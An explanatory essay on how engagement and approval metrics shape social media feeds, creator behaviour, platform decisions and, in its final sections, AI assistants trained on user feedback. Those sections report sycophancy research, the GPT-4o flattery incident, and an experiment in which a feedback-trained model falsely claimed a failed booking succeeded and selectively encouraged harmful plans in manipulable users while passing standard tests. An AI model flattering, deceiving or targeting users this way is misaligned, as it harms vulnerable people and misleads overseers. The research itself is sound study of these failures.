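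People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, as Pandey and Milli wrote in a summary with the same title, but not its political ones. This suggests that the algorithm's choices suited users reasonably well on most subjects but badly on politics. The results don't support the popular idea that it mostly shows people things they dislike.

The researchers also ranked each person's twenty tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement algorithm's choices, but largely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those they agree with. People might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents, but the twenty may have included few of these because the engagement algorithm had picked half the set.

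A later study of X points to replies as one cause of the mismatch. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values. But the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). In a related result, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reported that when people could rank their feeds by values they chose, the new order was unrelated to the engagement ranking.

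The conflict appeared mainly in the posts people replied to. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. Epstein and colleagues only observed people's feeds, so their data can't prove that the replies were responsible.

Better evidence comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding angrily. X changed that part in July 2026 to favour friends' posts, and Bier said this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, a predicted reply has a weight of 20 instead of 5 if the user and the author follow each other.

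The study's data came from September and October 2024, so its findings may not describe X's current feed. X has also changed the general weight of replies. In the first weights it released, a reply counted for 54 times as much as a like, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. An early revision halved that to 27, based on the figures in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the 2026 figure is 10.

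### Asking for quality and clicking on something else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) more directly tested the difference between what people want and what they click in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. The posts ranged from fact-checks and science news to conspiracy theories and posts from highly partisan pages. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed.

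Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. In a later interview, 20 of them built a feed for an imaginary user of about their own age. The sources they put at the top were more reliable than those at the top of a feed ranked by total engagement. The two kinds of feed had a similar mix of political views, which is some reason to doubt that stated preferences must produce an echo chamber.

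Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who showed a gap between what they wanted and what they clicked on. This excluded four of the 38 eligible participants, so it probably had little effect on the results.

A bigger problem is that the study's definition of a gap was too easy to meet. A participant counted as having one if she engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content no more than one coin. But anyone who spreads ten coins evenly over eight posts has to give most of them only one, so a person with no preference could meet the definition. Participants also found the feeds they had built more satisfying than the engagement feed, which is unsurprising. The study is better evidence of how young people think about their feeds than of how many of them click on things they don't want.

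### The case for trusting clicks

A defender of engagement ranking could accept all these results and say the surveys are misleading. People may tell researchers they want fact-checks because it sounds respectable, but when they scroll in private, they spend their time on what interests them. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, which found that lower-quality news sources drew more engagement. If this happens almost everywhere, the cause may be what people like rather than how any one company ranks its posts.

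Research on YouTube gives this argument some support. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, so these viewers may have been looking for such content. The studies followed fears among critics that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos.

But people's actions can give conflicting evidence of what they want. Someone who replies to a false claim about vaccines may want to correct it without wanting to see more like it. Following an account usually involves more thought than a quick reply, and in Epstein and colleagues' study, the accounts people followed matched their values better than the posts the algorithm promoted. Even a company that ignores surveys must therefore decide which actions best show what people want.

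Clicks are probably good evidence in many cases. If thousands of people choose one calculus lesson over another, it may well be the better lesson. Clicks are least reliable when people act quickly and later regret it, as often happens with political arguments.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

A feed can show people more hostile posts without changing their politics. In separate experiments during the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. They showed the newest posts first, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes. However, showing the newest posts first made people use the platforms less, which suggests that the usual ranking was good for business.

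Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for the lack of political effects. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The Meta researchers had tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, but this study also included people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

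Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after switching it off. An experiment that only removes an algorithm could therefore miss an influence the algorithm has already had.

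The comparison is imperfect because the people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to avoid it. Only about a quarter of participants started on the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence than the rest. Neither switch changed *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

William Brady and colleagues had more control over the ranking because Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes their eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the vote and nearly 80% more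 afterwards.

People using the engagement feed saw the network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how strongly others disapproved of toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly. Another group, whose feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than the engagement feed group did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other networks.

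*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative rankings. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or changed them in one of five ways. One version moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also moved toxic posts down. The other three added reliable news, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

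On average, these changes reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is a small effect, though the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. In an earlier ten-day experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts lower in users' X feeds and reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

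Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. Contrary to the Bluesky result, people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which suggests that a less divisive feed is not always more pleasant.

The effect on the companies' income would probably vary. With the new rankings, people spent about 19 seconds more a day on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit. At the advertising rate in the earlier example, a platform with 100 million users would lose about $185,000 a day if each user spent 22 fewer seconds a day on it. The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform changed its own ranking, because the change would also reach phones and influence what people post.

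## How creators, users and companies respond to engagement ranking

Experiments that rearrange people's feeds mostly leave the supply of posts unchanged. Over a longer period, creators notice which posts do well and make more like them. Users work out how their clicks affect the ranking and start to click differently. A company's staff may discover that the ranking does harm, and its managers then have to decide how much engagement or revenue to give up to reduce that harm.

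### Why good posts have clickbait headlines

One might expect engagement ranking to make creators replace good work with clickbait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, found that it can encourage both at once. In their model, creators compete for a recommendation by choosing how much quality and how much clickbait to put into a post. A simple version has three formulas:

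engagement = quality + clickbait

reader's benefit = b + quality − clickbait/t

creator's cost = quality + γ × clickbait

Here b is the value to readers of a post that took no effort, t is their tolerance for clickbait, and γ, which is always less than 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement, excluding any that would make readers worse off, because readers would ignore it. The creator of the recommended post receives a reward of 1.

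Creators can raise engagement with less effort by adding clickbait than by improving a post, so they add it until readers are about to lose interest. After that, they can add more only if they also improve the post, which means the best posts contain the most clickbait.

This table shows the average post that readers see when two creators compete, with b = 0.5 and t = 1:

| How the platform ranks posts | Quality | Clickbait | Reader's benefit |
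|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| By engagement, if clickbait is free | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| By engagement, if clickbait costs half as much as quality | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When clickbait takes no effort and readers are all alike, ranking posts by engagement produces as much quality as ranking them by quality. Every creator can add the same clickbait, so they can only outdo one another by making better posts. When clickbait takes effort, they put less effort into quality.

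Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit them. But the last column shows that better posts don't necessarily help readers. When clickbait takes no effort, creators add so much that it cancels the whole benefit of higher quality. Readers would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then put no effort into their posts.

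The results are less clear when readers differ. If some tolerate far more clickbait than others, each creator may aim at a single group. The creator then has less to gain and puts less effort into quality, even if clickbait takes no effort to produce. In one example with ten such groups, average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. In another example, engagement ranking produces less engagement than quality ranking would, so a company interested only in advertising revenue would have reason to rank by quality if it could measure quality. But in some cases with two kinds of reader, engagement ranking serves people better than random recommendations.

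Tweets collected by Milli and colleagues weakly support the model's prediction that quality and clickbait go together. With likes representing quality and anger representing clickbait, angrier tweets did have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the algorithmic feed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The support is weak partly because people may have liked some of those tweets for their anger.

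### Learning to express outrage

Creators in this model plan their posts carefully, but people can also adapt without a plan. William Brady, who later led the Bluesky experiment, and his colleagues studied whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin et al., 2021), they analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, and the others about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. The researchers detected moral outrage with software trained on 26,000 labelled tweets.

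People whose outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect is small but could build up over time. It was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, which may mean they had already learned what their followers liked. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and for the likes they received on other posts, but acknowledged that their analysis couldn't prove the likes caused the outrage.

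In two experiments with 120 people each, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented social network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, one group received more likes for neutral tweets, and its members learned to post those instead.

People also imitated what they saw. On their first choice, before they had received any likes, those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by almost five to one.

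The experiments show that likes can change what people choose to post, but the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, and people on real platforms may care less about them. The engagement feed in the Bluesky experiment didn't significantly change how people posted, but that experiment didn't directly change how many likes their posts received.

If the effect is real, a company can encourage outrage without intending to. Its ranking determines how many people see a post, which limits how many likes it can get. Users then learn from those likes, as the sales staff in Lagerros's essay learned from praise.

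### Users who click to steer their feeds

Some users adapt deliberately. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had people listen to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose the songs at random, but before the second session the researchers told one group that it would learn their tastes more from likes and dislikes, and another that it would learn more from listening time. People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second.

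The researchers also told about half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the rest, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to get better recommendations later.

Participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. But those who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause and rewind more often, and nobody had told them that the player tracked their use of those controls.

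In a survey afterwards, about 47% of the 657 participants described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough because the question suggested examples of such behaviour, and the researchers sorted the written answers with ChatGPT, whose results varied widely from one run to the next. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist.

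People sometimes click to influence what they are recommended later, so clicks are a less reliable record of what they enjoy than they appear to be. A like may mean that a listener enjoyed the song, or that she disliked it but wants to hear other songs in the same style. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, clicks are misleading because people act on impulse.

Users' efforts to steer their recommendations could cause a company to misread its own tests. Suppose people click "like" more often under a new version of the ranking software because they are working harder to correct bad recommendations. Managers may wrongly conclude that people prefer the new version. Cen and colleagues point out that clicks collected under one ranking system may not be comparable with those collected under another.

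Steering can also help a platform understand its users. The Blink-182 listener's thumbs-up was a poor guide to their opinion of that song but a fairly accurate sign of what they wanted next. The study didn't test whether people who steer get better recommendations. Most platforms also don't tell users so plainly which actions count. X is an exception, and someone who has read its weights might copy a post's link just to see more posts like it.

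### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. A few weeks later he told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

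Facebook chose a points system to measure meaningful interactions. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the system in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like was initially worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. As on X, an angry argument could earn as many points as a friendly conversation. Facebook had accepted less viewing time but was now pursuing a different kind of engagement.

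According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the new ranking had pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

Some Facebook employees proposed removing the boost its ranking software gave to posts it expected people to reshare many times. Facebook did this for political and health posts in 2020. But according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the interactions the company was measuring.

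Facebook replied that any ranking system will promote some objectionable posts and that it had a team working to find and limit them. It also argued that its ranking wasn't the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

The documents are better evidence of how managers made this decision than of how much harm the ranking did. A party that runs negative campaigns has reason to blame Facebook for them. Removing reshared posts in the 2020 election experiments had no detectable effect on polarisation, but those experiments couldn't show how politicians would behave if Facebook changed everyone's feed. The memo describes a manager making a safety measure depend on how much it would reduce engagement, which is more direct evidence of a conflict between purpose and reward.

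Sometimes a company loses very little engagement when it changes its ranking. Facebook originally gave the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. Staff argued about the angry face for years, and the company reduced its weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in October 2021, people then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

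YouTube accepted a larger loss in 2012, when it began to consider how long people watched a video as well as how often they clicked. Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer there, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%. As at Facebook, managers were willing to lose one kind of engagement partly because they had found another they considered a better measure.

### What Meta would pay to remove scams

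Scam advertisements create a more direct conflict, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes money from the people defrauding its users. In November 2025 Horwitz, who had moved to Reuters, reported on another set of internal documents in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion clearly suspicious scam advertisements a day.

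Meta's software estimated the chance that each advertiser was a fraud. The company banned advertisers only if that chance was at least 95%, and charged suspects below that threshold higher prices instead. If the estimates were accurate, about 90 out of 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds would be frauds, and all 100 could keep advertising.

Meta meant the higher prices to make scams less profitable, and they also made up for some of the revenue it lost by showing fewer scam ads. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that tests after the change found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

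According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not reduce the company's total revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million, in the first half of the year. This limit included losses from blocking honest advertisers by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Another document said that the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

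The $135 million limit was about 4% of that $3.5 billion, but the team could have blocked a larger share of scam advertisements because advertisers bid against one another for space. If a scammer would pay $10 and the next bidder, an honest shop, would pay $9, blocking the scammer costs Meta only $1. At those prices, the team could have blocked $1.35 billion worth of scam advertisements before reaching its limit. Managers capped the cost of protecting users, but we can't infer from that how many scams they were willing to tolerate.

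Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but declined to provide it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work.

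Some of the documents support Meta's claim that it was trying to improve. Its managers planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. In December 2025, a second Reuters investigation described a special team that had reduced banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of 2024. But according to one document, Meta asked the team to pause after Zuckerberg became involved, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

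Leaked documents are good evidence of what employees measured and discussed, but less reliable evidence of what the company did, because managers can later reject a proposal or change a target. Journalists also depend on what their sources choose to give them. But Meta could have answered part of the criticism by publishing its revised estimate, so it is reasonable to give its objection less weight.

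Leaks can also make a company look worse than a rival that never studied the problem. Meta, for example, could have avoided the leak of its estimated income from scams by never making the estimate. Managers who fear bad publicity therefore have a reason to stop measuring harm, even though employees can't reduce it very effectively without measurements.

### What the courts decided

Lawsuits can produce a fuller record than leaks, because courts can order a company to hand over documents and its witnesses can explain them. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

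The New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he called its platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. Meta disputed the ruling and said it would appeal.

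The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming her mental health. It concluded that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July.

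These verdicts support the claim that engagement can conflict with users' interests, but they don't confirm every document or accusation in the cases. American civil juries generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a verdict of liability doesn't show which documents the jurors believed. The Los Angeles jury also decided what had harmed one person, not how social media affects young people on average.

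In filings that became public in November 2025, lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. The filing is evidence that the study took place, but the lawyers' explanation of why it ended is an allegation.

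The New Mexico ruling required Meta to develop better ways of identifying children under 13 but did not require it to change its ranking. The state had asked for changes to the recommendation system. Judge Biedscheid decided that ordering them could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post.

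## AI models trained on the approval of users and audiences

Authors can learn what to write next from the likes their posts receive. Developers of AI assistants can use approval more directly, by training a model to produce answers people like. They generally promise honest help, and approval is a reasonable measure of it, since few people approve of a useless answer. But people also like being told they are right. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

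OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how approval affects ChatGPT. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, some of which measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether people like it. Developers commonly measure whether people like an answer with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI then gives promising versions to a small number of users and compares how they rate and use each one. Approval can therefore influence both how a model is trained and which version OpenAI releases.

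### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user mentions a false belief. Before reinforcement learning, the model endorses the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time.

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

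A 55% preference gives the agreeable answer a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a lead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers usually try to raise a model's scores without moving it too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score),

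where β is how hard the training pushes. With β = 1, one round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.22. If the developers repeat this, starting each time from the latest model, the effect compounds:

| Rounds of training | Odds of agreement | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 65% |
| 20 | 13.8 | 93% |

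The raters never preferred agreement by more than 55 to 45, but the model ends up endorsing the false belief almost every time. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, ten rounds would have cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without starting this process, because the strength of their preferences also matters. Suppose they favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons but favour correction by 95 to 5 in a tenth, perhaps because the mistaken belief is dangerous. In log-odds, the nine comparisons add up to 1.8 in favour of agreement, while the tenth counts for 2.9 in favour of correction, so corrections score higher on average. Gentle training would then make the model agree less.

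Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

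They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the rest. So reward models score truthful answers higher more often than not, but training can still make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

In principle, developers could cancel the advantage of agreeable answers by subtracting it from their scores, which in the example would mean subtracting 0.2. They would need software that can recognise when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. But users often only hint at what they believe, and a model can endorse a belief by leaving things out.

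### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of them got GPT-4o by default. OpenAI was preparing an update with a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

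Engineers built many versions of the update and tried the best few on some of ChatGPT's users. A version they called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI's figures from users were favourable, but some of its own experts had an unfavourable opinion of HH. The results of its automated behaviour tests also looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Managers chose to release HH, and by Friday 25 April every user had it.

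Complaints began at once. When someone mockingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including answers that fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

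OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The fuller account of 2 May said the update had combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

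The second explanation is more informative, but it doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment. To isolate the signal's effect, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

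The accounts also differ on what managers knew beforehand. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt that the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Either way, managers had a warning and gave more weight to the users' response.

Users liked HH in the test but hated it a few days later. The people who complained publicly may have been unusual. Praise may also be pleasant at first but irritating with repetition, in which case a short test would favour a flattering model. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits the second explanation.

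After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored the March version of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. It was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

### Counting the people who come back

OpenAI's product managers had been interested in repeat visits for some time. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to Nick Turley, who later became head of the product. Some researchers saw no reason to care about this. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

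Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models, and the number of daily users rose sharply. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Low (2025) reproduced the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

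The difference between the two sets of results shows that approval reflected something other than scientific ability. Users may have been responding to flattery, clearer writing or a friendlier tone, and they may reasonably value the last two.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The company also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

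This is a better measure than session length if people can tell whether their visits help them, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes. But it also gives managers a number to pursue. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. ChatGPT still missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

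The harm done by ChatGPT's sycophancy is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it; nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, so neither figure measures how many people the chatbot harmed. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst social and emotional outcomes on average. That may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more, and MIT Media Lab cautioned that such correlations were not causal.

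### Advice about a quarrel

Experiments can show how flattery affects people in less extreme circumstances. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first asked 11 AI models about 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In every dispute, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. On average, the models said that person was not at fault 51% of the time.

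In response to another set of messages, the models also endorsed harmful or irresponsible actions in 47% of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model took a clear side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to flatter people or not to. This table shows the difference the flattering version made, on scales from 1 to 7.

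| | Imagined dispute | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

When the quarrels were real, people were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends after using the flattering model. People still rated its answers 9% higher in both experiments, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by asking people which they preferred or counting return visits would probably have chosen the one that made them less willing to make amends.

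The second experiment used ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have been right and had nothing to apologise for. It also measured what participants said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Because everyone talked to an AI model, the results don't show whether an ordinary assistant makes people less conciliatory than they would be with no advice.

### Learning which users to manipulate

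A model trained on approval may learn worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of situation.

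In one experiment, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it came to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When people asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the disadvantages. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

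At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call the manipulable users gullible.

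This behaviour is hard to detect. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find only two with vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original because they didn't include the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

The obvious remedies were also unreliable. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success. But the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the second model was worse at detecting.

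The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people do. It does show that developers can't rely on the rarity of vulnerable users to prevent harm. Those users' ratings are enough to shape how the model treats them, even if the other 98% rate answers sensibly.

### Winning sales, votes and attention

Companies and political campaigns may train models to persuade audiences as well as to please the person asking. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

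For each example, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the finished messages for false claims.

These are the results for the second method:

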